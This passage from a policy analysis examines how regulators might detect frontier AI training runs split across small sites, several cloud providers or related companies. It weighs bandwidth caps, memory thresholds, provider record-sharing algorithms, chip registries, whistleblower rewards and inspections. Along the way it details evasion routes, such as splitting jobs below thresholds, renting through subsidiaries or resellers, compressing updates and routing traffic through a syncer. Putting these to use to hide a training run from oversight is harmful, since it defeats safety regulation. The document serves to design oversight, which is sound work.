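Nobody appears to have published a study of which pod size and cap would best separate training from other work. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and say that setting a real limit would require detailed discussions with AI developers. A useful study would measure how well models of different sizes train at around 1 megabit a second when the developer can change the interval, the compression and the model size. The 0.09 figure above doesn't answer this because it applies only when all three are held constant.

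### Caps on internet connections

A developer's undeclared sites would need an internet connection, though it would not have a regulator's switch on it. The simulator that gave the costs of the small-site runs also gives the cost of reaching a C_local of 10^25 FLOP with different connections. Each site again has at most 16 H100-equivalents, and C_quality again reflects how good the finished model is.

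| Connection at each site | Sites | Model size | C_quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | 91 billion | 5.7 × 10^24 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 23 | 91 billion | 4.5 × 10^24 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | 160 billion | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | 250 billion | 6.2 × 10^24 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | 310 billion | 9.5 × 10^24 | $2.79 billion |

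A slower connection clearly makes the run more expensive, but cutting the speed from 30 to 10 megabits a second multiplies the cost by 24, which is hard to explain. Replicas could compensate for a connection three times slower by training alone for three times as long, and Rahman's formula for rare synchronisation gives only a small penalty for that. Rahman also says that DiLoCo still works at lower speeds with longer intervals and more compression. In the simulator's result, pairs of sites instead divide a model's layers and exchange updates every four steps, so some other assumption probably causes the jump. The most expensive run also produces a better model than the others, so the costs are less directly comparable. A regulator therefore can't rely on $2.8 billion as the real price of a 10-megabit cap.

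Rahman rejects such caps anyway, because they would be almost impossible to enforce. In April 2026 the average American household connection downloaded at 310 megabits a second and uploaded at 57. In the simulator, a developer with that connection would pay $30.7 million, the same as one with 100 megabits a second. A cap would have to be far below what ordinary households already have, and nobody could check every broadband customer. A site with hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars could also easily afford a faster connection. Rahman judges that the caps would be highly effective against private developers and much less so against governments, and would put an "extreme" burden on everyone else.

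These are good reasons to reject a cap on public internet access. They are much weaker reasons to reject a cap on a data centre that inspectors already know about, where the operator has agreed to the limit and few other people use the connection. The caps on pods would fail for different reasons, mainly that the developer could adapt to them and that they would conflict with customers' needs.

### Registration above 16 H100s

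A regulator could require owners to register all but the smallest sites instead of limiting the bandwidth of small ones. MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (15,840 trillion FLOP a second). It would treat chips as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together.

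The last condition already covers distributed training over slow connections, but MIRI acknowledges in its blog post on the subject that a ban isn't necessarily enforceable. An inspector who found one small site might not be able to show that it worked with others, and its owner could deny it.

Sites can also have about the same computing power but very different amounts of memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as slightly less than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of fast memory, more than three times as much. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which avoids much of the waste from overtraining a small one. Rahman therefore recommends a second threshold of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. Owners would have to register a cluster that exceeded either limit.

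Under the memory limit, an unregistered site could have only 16 of those A100s, with the computing power of about five H100s. The largest model a site could hold would shrink from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters. The developer could overtrain a smaller model or split the layers of a larger one across sites. Rahman estimates that this would require about five times as many sites and raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by roughly 50%. That would take the $30.7 million run to about $46 million. The cost would rise less than the number of sites because each site would have less hardware.

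The earlier post from MIRI also gives five times as many sites, but it says the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. The two estimates probably refer to different runs. Rahman's 50% is for 10^25 FLOP, while the post doesn't give a size. Rahman also changed the simulator's standard compression from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant-72B appeared, and the post, which summarises then-unpublished research, may have used different settings.

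Neither figure applies to the largest runs. In Rahman's published results, the cheapest way to reach GPT-5's compute or 10^26 FLOP already uses sites with 16 H100s. Each site has exactly 1,280 GB of memory, which doesn't exceed the limit, so the new rule would add nothing to the cost. The same is true of the 10^25 FLOP run with connections of 300 megabits a second or more. Rahman argues that a developer could easily pay for such connections, so the 50% increase might be avoidable too. The memory limit closes a real gap, but it is much weaker than "nearly doubles" suggests. It mainly constrains developers who have to rely on older chips or slow connections.

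Registration seems to burden legitimate users much less than breaking up their clusters would, because it doesn't slow any chip down. Rahman expects workstations with four to eight chips and servers with 640 GB to stay well below the memory limit. This is right for servers with eight H100s but not for newer ones. By Rahman's figures for Nvidia's GB200 racks, eight of their chips have the computing power of about 18 H100s and 1,536 GB of memory, so a server with eight such chips would exceed both thresholds. As universities and small companies replaced their servers, more of them would have to register unless the regulator raised the limits, which would also allow larger unregistered sites.

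The thresholds would not stop the three companies with 10,000 chips each from training a model together. Each company would be registered, with more than 600 times the computing power that requires registration, but the regulator would still need evidence that their clusters were working on the same model.

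## Rented chips and records held by different cloud providers

A developer that trains on 30,000 chips may not own any of them. Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell computing time in them. A provider has to record which customer uses which machines, at least for billing, so its records could help a regulator work out run totals on rented chips. But one run can use chips from several providers, and each provider has records only of its own customers.

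### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud providers help AI regulators much as banks help financial regulators. Providers would keep records, check some of what their customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. The researchers read the privacy policies of large and small companies and held six interviews with providers to find out what providers already collect.

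| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
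| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not apply |

The billing records are the most useful for run totals. A provider can put them into the Commission's first formula, with the chips' rated speed and an assumed utilisation, to calculate roughly the most compute the customer could have put into one run with that provider, whatever the chips were doing.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. But at the H100's rated 16-bit speed and the same utilisation, those chips would do about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 38,000 would be enough. A provider that checked only customers with at least 60,000 chips would miss some who could cross the threshold in 90 days.

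Direct measurements can improve the estimate, but providers can't always make them. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines without the provider's own software, which makes it hard for the provider to measure how busy the chips are. The provider still controls the network and can meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Some providers charge for this traffic.

Cloud providers mostly can't see what their customers are computing. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer customers encryption and confidential computing, and their policies limit when staff may access customer data. Amazon's and Microsoft's customers can also keep the encryption keys to themselves. A provider may therefore know that two customers each use 10,000 chips but be unable to check whether both are training the same model.

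Heim and colleagues think it is relatively easy to detect a run that one customer spreads across a single provider's data centres. They expect detection to be much harder when the run uses several providers, because someone has to combine the providers' records.

### Sorting jobs by size

Seferis and Fist worked out how a regulator might use such records to find divided runs. Their claims about what providers can record come from *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Fist also worked on, so their paper is not independent evidence on that point.

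Their first algorithm sorts each job into one of three classes:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer declares it as training, the provider classes it as "training".
2. For any other job, the provider looks up the total compute, the rate in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between servers.
3. If all three reach their thresholds, which Seferis and Fist call C, R and B, the job is also "training".
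4. If only one or two do, it is "potentially training".
5. If none do, it is "non-training".

They suggest 10^24 FLOP for C and the speed of the best available links for B, which might be 400 gigabits a second. R should be so low that nobody working below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP and a limit of three years, that gives

R = 10^26 ÷ (3 × 365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP a second,

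which is about 2,700 H100s at 40% of their rated speed. Here is how four jobs would come out if none of the customers declared training:

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Rate (FLOP a second) | Links between servers | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of a joint run, 10,000 H100s for 97 days | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^18 | 400 Gbit/s | Training |
| A chatbot service, 5,000 H100s for 30 days | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^18 | 400 Gbit/s | Training |
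| A university project, 64 H100s for 10 days | 2.2 × 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 400 Gbit/s | Potentially training |
| One server, 8 H100s for 10 days | 2.7 × 10^21 | 3.2 × 10^15 | None | Non-training |

In practice, the algorithm classifies jobs by their size and equipment rather than by what they do. It counts the chatbot service as training because the service rents the same kind of hardware as a training run. It treats the university project as suspect only because the project's servers have fast links, which is true of nearly any job on a modern AI cluster.

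Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect some harmless jobs than miss a dangerous one. It also keeps the small parts of a heavily divided run on the list for the next stage. But they propose that providers report only "large enough" jobs to a central body, so any parts below the regulator's limit will be missing from the central records.

### Adding up jobs at three providers

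The second algorithm takes one customer at a time and looks for groups of jobs that might belong together:

1. List all the customer's jobs that the first algorithm flagged, including those that have not started yet.
2. Choose a period and find the jobs within it that ran one after another. Add up their compute and their running time.
3. Find the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, D. Add up their compute too.
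4. Combine jobs of both kinds and add them up in the same way.
5. If any of these sums reaches the legal threshold, here 10^26 FLOP, or if its rate reaches R, mark the customer for inspection.
6. Repeat this for every other period.

As written, the algorithm goes through every possible subset of jobs, about a trillion for 40 jobs. A regulator could avoid most of this work by adding up only the largest group, because adding a job never lowers the total compute.

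Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s from each of three providers for 97 days and uses them all to train one model. If the providers don't share records, each sees only a job of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Each provider would still mark the developer for inspection, and could do so on the first day, because the job runs at nearly four times R.

If the providers do share records, the regulator sees three simultaneous jobs under one customer's name. If the jobs exchange more than D, the regulator adds up their compute and gets the correct total of 10^26 FLOP. So the rate alone is enough to raise an alarm, but the regulator needs the joined records to find the total.

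The rate test works especially well when a developer divides a run into successive jobs. Any run that reaches 10^26 FLOP in less than three years has an average rate above R, and the jobs can't all be slower than the average. So at least one provider will see a job above R, even if it knows nothing about the other jobs. For this reason, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record rates as well as totals.

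Parts that run in parallel are harder to catch because each works at only a fraction of the run's total rate. A 97-day run works at about eleven times R, so it would have to be split into about eleven equal parts to bring each down to R. An 18-month run, the longest that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to accept, works at only about twice R, so two parts would be enough. The regulator would then need joined records even to notice the run.

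The test would also raise many false alarms. If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate were as fast as H100s, they could run about 7,500 jobs of 2,700 chips at once. Most of these jobs would probably be ordinary business. Seferis and Fist find this acceptable because they expect only a few companies to train frontier models, but many more companies run large services for customers.

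An inspection of only one provider may also be inconclusive. Inspectors would find 10,000 chips training a model with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which California allows without imposing any frontier duties. They would have to ask whether the job was part of a larger training run.

### How many providers could take part

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, so only a few companies would have to exchange records. Heim and colleagues also think the number is small. They argue that a developer would have to split a run across more than ten providers to stay below a threshold, because each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute and the threshold is set just above what the current generation uses.

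That reasoning still works for the largest runs, but California's threshold is now well below the frontier, and a run that barely exceeds it can be split among just three providers.

The relevant providers also outnumber those that could host a whole frontier run, because each has to host only part of it. At the prices Rahman uses, a cluster of 10,000 H100s costs about $500 million and one of 2,700 about $135 million. Far more companies can raise those sums than can build a site for 100,000 chips. The 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owning company would fill 450 clusters of 10,000. There is no reason to think anyone has arranged them that way, but a regulator can't confirm the figure of "fewer than ten" while so many chips are unaccounted for.

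Smaller providers have already taken part in divided runs. Some of INTELLECT-1's providers went by nicknames, so a regulator may learn little from a provider's name. That run was tiny, though, and nobody was trying to evade a rule.

Resellers and marketplaces complicate the records further. A reseller rents chips in bulk and sublets them, while a marketplace connects machine owners with customers. If a cloud provider rents 20,000 chips to a reseller, its records show one large customer, though fifty unrelated companies may be using the chips. A developer who rents through three resellers would appear in the providers' records as three customers or not at all. Resellers would have to identify their own customers and report them under the same system for the totals to be right.

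For the largest developers, a provider's records are much closer to self-reporting, because these companies often own their data centres or have close ties to their provider. Google is both provider and developer. Heim and colleagues point to the partnerships between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, and warn that such companies have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

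### What providers would have to share

To protect customers' privacy, Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider might report to the government only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This limit would be sensible if each run used only one provider. In the three-provider example, each provider sees a job at a third of the threshold, so none has grounds for suspicion and the government receives no reports.

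Seferis and Fist's method therefore needs routine reports on large jobs, whether or not they look suspicious. A report could be short, since it would need only the customer, the dates, the number and type of chips, the speed of their links and the volume of outside traffic, but no code or data. Sending it to a regulator rather than to other providers would reduce the risk that competitors learn about one another's business. Heim and colleagues mention commercial secrets and antitrust law as obstacles to direct sharing.

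Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers. This works only if a customer has the same identifier at every provider. If each provider assigned its own, the developer would appear as three unrelated customers. Some central body would have to issue the identifiers or check that they match, and would need the real names to do so.

Providers in different countries may also refuse to report to the same government. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the customer's home government, which could then exchange some information with the United States. All three reports on a developer based in one country would then reach one office. If the developer rented through subsidiaries in three countries, the reports would go to three governments, and someone would again have to combine them.

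### Related companies and the rule for cash

Combining providers' records doesn't help if the developer rents under several names. The second algorithm starts from one customer's identifier, so if three related companies each rent 10,000 chips, it never compares their jobs.

American banks, which must report cash transactions above $10,000, face a similar problem. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in a business day. Transactions at all of a bank's domestic branches count together. The next section (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) prohibits structuring transactions to evade the report.

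The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that oversees these reports, says banks should presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner (*Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership*, 2012). A bank can drop that presumption if the facts suggest otherwise, for example if the companies share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's expenses.

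FinCEN gives the example of two companies with one owner and one address that continually mix their funds. If one deposits $6,000 and the other $5,000 on the same day, the bank must report a deposit of $11,000. The bank must also add up deposits that one individual makes into different accounts, such as $5,000 into a personal account and $6,000 into an employer's.

Cloud providers could apply much the same tests. They often know who logs in to an account, from which internet addresses, and who pays. If the same engineers start jobs for three companies, or one company pays for all three, the provider has good reason to treat them as one customer. For the few customers who rent thousands of chips, the provider could also investigate who ultimately owns each one, as banks do for high-risk customers. Heim and colleagues recommend this because a well-funded developer could falsify ordinary identity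 documents.

The next table shows the largest total a regulator would find for the three-provider run, depending on who rents the chips and how the regulator groups the jobs.

| How the regulator groups jobs | One developer under its own name | Three subsidiaries of one company | Three independent partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider separately | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| By customer name | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
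| By ultimate owner | 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| By data exchanged, across all customers | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |

Grouping by owner catches the subsidiaries, but not partners with no common owner. The words "on behalf of" could cover the partners too, if a provider knew they were all working for one consortium. The EU's rule for consortia would add up their compute, but it relies on them to say they are a consortium.

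The cash rule also depends on what a single bank knows. Someone who deposits $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at another gives neither bank a reason to report. A compute rule modelled too closely on it would likewise miss training runs split between cloud providers, so the regulator would have to add up the compute used across them.

Resellers resemble the agents who handle cash for a bank or a money-transfer company. FinCEN has considered a case where a customer brought cash to two agents of one such company on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. In its 2012 guidance, FinCEN also cites an older ruling that attributes an agent's knowledge of multiple transactions to the bank. If cloud regulators adopted that principle, a provider would be treated as knowing what its resellers knew.

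Compute is harder to add up than cash, though, because two training jobs by one company may produce two unrelated models. A sum by owner is therefore only an upper limit on the size of any one run, like the sum from a licence ledger, and it has to cover months or years instead of a day. FinCEN's presumption that related companies are independent might also be too generous here. So few groups rent thousands of chips that a regulator could reasonably treat related companies as one until they show that their jobs are separate.

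The ban on structuring may be the easiest part to copy. In the process Heim and colleagues describe, large customers declare what their jobs are for. A provider could also ask whether a job belongs to a larger run and who else is taking part. A customer hiding a divided run would then have to lie, and documents or testimony could later prove the lie.

### Traffic between rented clusters

Grouping jobs by the data they exchange looks like the best method in the table because it doesn't depend on names. Seferis and Fist argue that a joint run will be detectable because its parts must exchange updates. They write that even a thousandfold reduction in this traffic would leave a large amount at regular intervals, while an ordinary training run shouldn't exchange any data with the outside world.

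Compression has since gone well beyond a thousandfold. Consider one replica of a 72-billion-parameter model, with the step time and compression of Covenant-72B:

| What the replica sends in a day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed updates after every step | 620 TB |
| Uncompressed updates every 30 minutes | 14 TB |
| Compressed updates every 30 minutes | 95 GB |
| One full checkpoint to storage elsewhere | 860 GB |

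The compressed updates average about 9 megabits a second, roughly a ninth of the traffic from copying one full checkpoint a day to another company's storage, which is a normal precaution against losing work. An innocent training run may therefore send data to another provider too, and volume alone would not distinguish a joint run from a backup. The direction of the traffic is more useful, because a replica also receives updates, while backup traffic mostly goes one way.

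The threshold D needs to be much lower than Seferis and Fist's description suggests. They would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then reduce the result by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 and a 97-day run, ordinary training would exchange about 1.1 million TB, at 810 GB every 6.2 seconds. With compressed updates of 11 GB every half hour, a replica would send only about 51 TB.

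If D were 1,000 times smaller than the ordinary figure, it would be 1,100 TB, more than 20 times too high for the algorithm to catch the joint run. If D were 100,000 times smaller, it would be 11 TB, and the algorithm would catch the run. But copying 17 trillion tokens of training text, around 36 TB, from one cluster to another would also exceed that limit. A low D is workable because it applies only to jobs that the provider has already flagged, but it would link some unrelated runs.

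Kryś and colleagues are less confident that network traffic would reveal a split run. They think a provider might detect parallel parts of a run from the amount of data exchanged and the internet addresses involved, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. They also doubt that the timing of exchanges will be recognisable, because a developer can vary the interval between them to obscure the pattern.

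Rahman is more pessimistic about monitoring internet traffic in general. In the simulations, each small site needs less than 40 megabits a second for a run of more than 10^25 FLOP, which is below the average upload speed of an American household. Because most internet traffic is encrypted, an observer can see only how much data goes where. A site with a faster connection than it needs could also change the pattern of its traffic without slowing its chips. Rahman calls for more research but thinks evaders seem to have the advantage.

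Rahman's observer, however, has to search the whole internet for unregistered sites, while a regulator with combined cloud records starts from a list of large jobs, with their customers, dates and outside connections. A hundred such jobs would make 4,950 pairs to compare, which is manageable. Traffic is much better evidence in that setting, especially when another sign, such as a common owner, already links two jobs.

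The comparison would have to include indirect connections. If a developer used Google's Decoupled DiLoCo with each group of chips in a different cloud, the groups would communicate only through the syncer, so the algorithm's test for D would find nothing. The regulator would need to notice that all the jobs communicated with the same outside machine, which might be in a data centre that has no AI chips and doesn't have to report anything.

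Regular traffic between two flagged jobs is therefore a good reason to question their customers, but a lack of visible traffic is much weaker evidence that the jobs are separate.

### Customer checks and remote access in law

Under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, developers add up their own compute. The United States came closest to giving cloud providers a role in this accounting. Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to check who ultimately owned those customers and report certain large training runs. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses.

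The draft would have been of limited use against a divided run. It covered only foreign customers, and according to Lu, it defined a training run as a person's transaction with a provider to train a model, so the run in the example would count as three training runs, one for each provider. Heim and colleagues recommended extending identity checks to domestic developers of frontier models, because the government would otherwise have no way to check their reports.

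When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the draft lost only part of its basis, because it also implemented an order from his first term. Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025. Kryś and colleagues wrote the same year that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with divided runs. The legal position may have changed in 2026.

Renting also complicates export controls, the rules on which countries may buy advanced chips, because a foreign developer can use a chip over the internet while it stays in the provider's building. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that the government had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might be misused later. Its powers over foreign customers' accounts applied to malicious cyber activity and depended on a declared national emergency.

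The more recent American measures focus on where chips are. Nvidia's monitoring requirement for some overseas cloud providers, for example, would help a regulator establish how many chips a provider can rent out. It wouldn't show who rents them, which a regulator needs to know to add up the compute used in a run.

American constitutional law probably allows the kind of reports that Seferis and Fist need. Lu argues that the government can require providers to disclose objective figures such as computing power and training time, because customers have a weaker claim to privacy over usage records that a provider keeps anyway. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, protects encrypted content more strongly. Lu adds that a provider might count as an agent of the government if it had no purpose of its own for monitoring customers.

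Billing records are the safest under this argument, since providers need them for their business. Matching different customers' traffic only because a regulator wants it might be easier to challenge. Lu also argues that forcing providers to build decryption tools or make subjective judgements about a model's dangers could violate the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech.

These arguments come from one legal scholar, Lu, and courts have not settled them for AI training. If Lu is right, a regulator could require three providers to report the size and dates of their jobs, but it couldn't simply order them to open customers' files and compare the weights.

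## Registries, purchases, insiders and inspections

If a regulator can't open customers' files and compare their weights, it needs another reason to think that three jobs belong to one run. Ownership records, payments, employees and site visits can each supply one without relying on a chip's counter or network data.

### A registry of chips

A chip registry lists the owner and location of every AI chip. In the version Rahman describes, which Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 to enforce export controls, owners must report when they hold a chip, pass it on or scrap it. Manufacturers know how many chips they have sold, so a regulator can check the list with simple arithmetic:

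chips sold = chips registered + chips scrapped + chips missing

A hidden run has to use chips missing from the registry, or registered chips whose owners lie about what the chips are doing. Epoch AI can trace about 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. Rahman's run of 10^26 FLOP on small sites needs about 75,000 chips, so a registry would have to account for about 99.6% of all chips to leave too few for such a run. The run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 544. But the missing chips have many different owners, and an evader would have to collect them, so even a less complete registry would make a hidden run harder.

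A licensing scheme creates much of this registry as a by-product, because the issuer already has each chip's device ID and whatever the applicant declares about its owner and location. Regular renewals would also show roughly when each chip is working, but not where it is. Since the licences work offline, a front company could keep requesting them for chips it had already smuggled abroad.

Rahman would add location verification, which Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a reply that only it could produce, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be poor. The check also needs a network connection, which offline licensing was designed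 to avoid.

Rahman writes that location verification on enough chips would "preclude distributed training", because the authorities could find the sites and would notice if many chips stopped reporting. This is a good argument about secret sites, but it doesn't apply to the three companies with 10,000 licensed chips each, whose chips could all report their correct locations while training one model together.

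### Licensees that belong together

The issuer can look for such companies by searching its ledger for licensees that share an ultimate owner, engineers or an investor, that bought their chips in the same week, or whose licence requests start and stop together. The tests that American banks use for related companies would work here too, and the issuer could apply them to every licensee, while a bank can apply them only to its own customers.

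An issuer can use matching dates to decide which licensees to question first, but matching dates can't show that two licensees trained one model. Suppose 100 licensees have clusters of this size, and each starts one large job a year on a random date. About 95 of the 4,950 possible pairs of jobs would start within three days of each other by chance, and about two of those pairs would also end within three days of each other. Real dates would coincide more often, because many companies buy a new chip as soon as it is available.

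Ownership is stronger evidence, but a company can hide it. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. He writes that the Chinese company Huawei obtained millions of AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside finished chips) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023 and 2024 through a front company called Sophgo, so TSMC's orders listed the wrong customer.

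### More hardware for the same run

Hiding a run in small sites wastes compute, so the evader has to buy more chips, and each extra chip could be found missing from the registry. The next table compares the number of chips in four of Rahman's runs with the number a single cluster would need to reach the same C_local, using the same type of chip for the same 740 days at 40% of its rated speed.

| Run | Small sites | Chips in all the sites | Chips in one cluster |
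|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 | about 200 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 | about 4,800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 75,296 | about 2,000 |

The largest run needs nearly 40 times as many chips as it would in one cluster, mostly because its chips spend so much time waiting for data. The smallest needs only six extra chips, so inefficiency does almost nothing to help a registry at the 10^24 limit in MIRI's proposed agreement. The three companies with large clusters would need at most a few per cent more chips, if the small-scale experiments described earlier are a good guide.

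### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rated how well six countermeasures would work against private evaders and against governments, and how much they would burden everyone else. The paper recommends all of them except bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring.

| Countermeasure | Burden on others | Against states | Against private evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | Low | Medium | High |
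| Whistleblower programmes | Very low | Low | High |
| Short-notice inspections | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Registration above 1,280 GB of memory | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | Extreme | Low | High |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Medium | Very low | Very low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, and they assume that a government has already put each measure in place. Rahman rates bandwidth caps as highly effective against private evaders but elsewhere calls them "likely ineffective" because determined developers could get around them. The assumption explains this apparent contradiction. It also makes the registry look more effective than it would be today, since most chips in use can't verify their location.

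Rahman rates the registry highly because an evader would need large-scale smuggling or its own chip production to avoid it. The rating is lower against states, presumably because a government can manage either more easily than a company can. The memory limit gets a medium rating because it makes evasion more expensive without preventing it. Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because a small site's traffic looks much like a household's.

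### What the staff know

Whistleblower programmes reward and protect people who report wrongdoing by their employers. Rahman argues that they suit divided runs especially well, because people have to install and maintain the hardware at every site, and any of them might report the run. The programmes also need no new hardware, so they could work for chips already in use.

If n people know enough to report a run, and each independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance of at least one report is

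1 − (1 − p)^n

If one technician looks after ten sites and p is 1%, the 34 sites of the 10^25 run need four technicians, and the chance of a report is 4%. The 625 sites of the Llama run need 63 technicians, which raises the chance to 47%, and the 4,706 sites of the largest run need 471, which raises it to 99%. The 1% is only an illustration, but other values would give a similar pattern. Whistleblowing is therefore a serious threat to the largest hidden runs but a small one to the run that would cross the European threshold.

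In its post, MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites and considers it impossible to guarantee that none of the technicians would talk. But the largest run in Rahman's published results has 4,706 sites, and a technician who installs 16 chips in an office may not know what they are for.

If a run were divided among a few large clusters, fewer people would need to visit the sites, but the engineers would know much more. Whoever configures the exchange of updates between the three companies would know that the clusters are training one model, which no meter or registry could show.

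Rahman's model for a reward scheme is the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10–30% of any resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would copy it for violations of export controls. The Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2026, and the Congressional Record (2026) gives its terms:

- Someone whose original information leads to a fine would receive 10–30% of the money collected.
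- The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, to open an investigation.
- People could report anonymously, but might have to identify themselves to collect an award. Foreign citizens could apply too.
- An employee who lost a job for reporting could get it back, with double the lost pay.
- Compliance staff would generally have to tell their company first and wait 120 days before they could receive an award.

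The House has not yet passed the bill, as far as the published record shows. In late May, wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* listed it as held at the desk, meaning the House had received it but not sent it to a committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version in April by 43 votes to 1, according to wtfvote.us. Insiders already have other ways to report export violations, including a Justice Department pilot programme described in the National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

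None of this would reward someone for reporting a secret training run on legally purchased chips, because such a run breaks no export rule. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training, but a share of the fine may be too small to persuade insiders to report. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million, so an informant would get at most $300,000, which is probably less than many engineers on a frontier run earn in a year.

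### Purchases and payments

Investigators could also trace payments. Rahman thinks purchases on the scale of these runs are easy to detect in a market economy, and compares the task with catching people who structure cash deposits. A regulator could audit organisations it suspects of buying undisclosed hardware. Rahman's table includes no rating for financial inquiries.

The argument is convincing for the Llama run, with $441 million of hardware, and for the $3.8 billion run. It is much weaker for the 10^25 run, because each of the 34 sites costs about $900,000 to equip. If 34 separate companies each bought the equipment for one site, no single purchase would look unusual.

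Export controls give some idea of how well such inquiries work. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites Senator Mike Rounds, the sponsor of the whistleblower bill, as saying that reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per H100, $100 million buys 4,000 chips, more than seven times as many as the 10^25 run uses. Investigators do find trades of this size, but often only after the chips have moved.

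Investigations can also be slow. Commerce Department agents spent months looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, and that Commerce added the company to its Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, only on 23 November 2026. A developer could have finished three 97-day training runs between those two events.

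### Inspections at short notice

Short-notice inspections leave the owner little time to move equipment. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. These visits began in 2011 and stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Rahman cites them but mistakenly reports 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. They covered declared bases, so they are a better precedent for visiting registered clusters than for searching for secret ones.

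At 18 visits a year, inspectors choosing sites at random would rarely find a divided run. Suppose a registry lists 500 clusters of 10,000 chips, and three of them are training one model for 97 days. Inspectors would make about five visits in that time, with a 3% chance of reaching at least one of the three. They therefore need a lead from the ledger, an insider or a financial inquiry.

Inspections can be very effective when inspectors have a lead. Rahman argues that a single site may hold evidence that exposes the whole operation. But a run that uses a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without that site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time. This would also let inspectors compare checkpoint hashes from different buildings, as in the earlier example of two buildings with one model.

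### Combining the measures

Two international schemes combine several of these measures. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which proposed the network taps described earlier, sets out six independent layers of verification. According to Rahman, one layer is whistleblower programmes and the sixth is conventional intelligence work, alongside hardware-based methods.

The second scheme is MIRI's proposed agreement, written by Scher and colleagues. It would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning above 10^23, and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. The participating governments would first locate and track a very large share of existing AI chips. They would then rely on registration, rewards and legal protection for informants, and inspections. The United States and China could each demand an inspection of a particular site or choose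 sites at random. MIRI concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep a split run secret.
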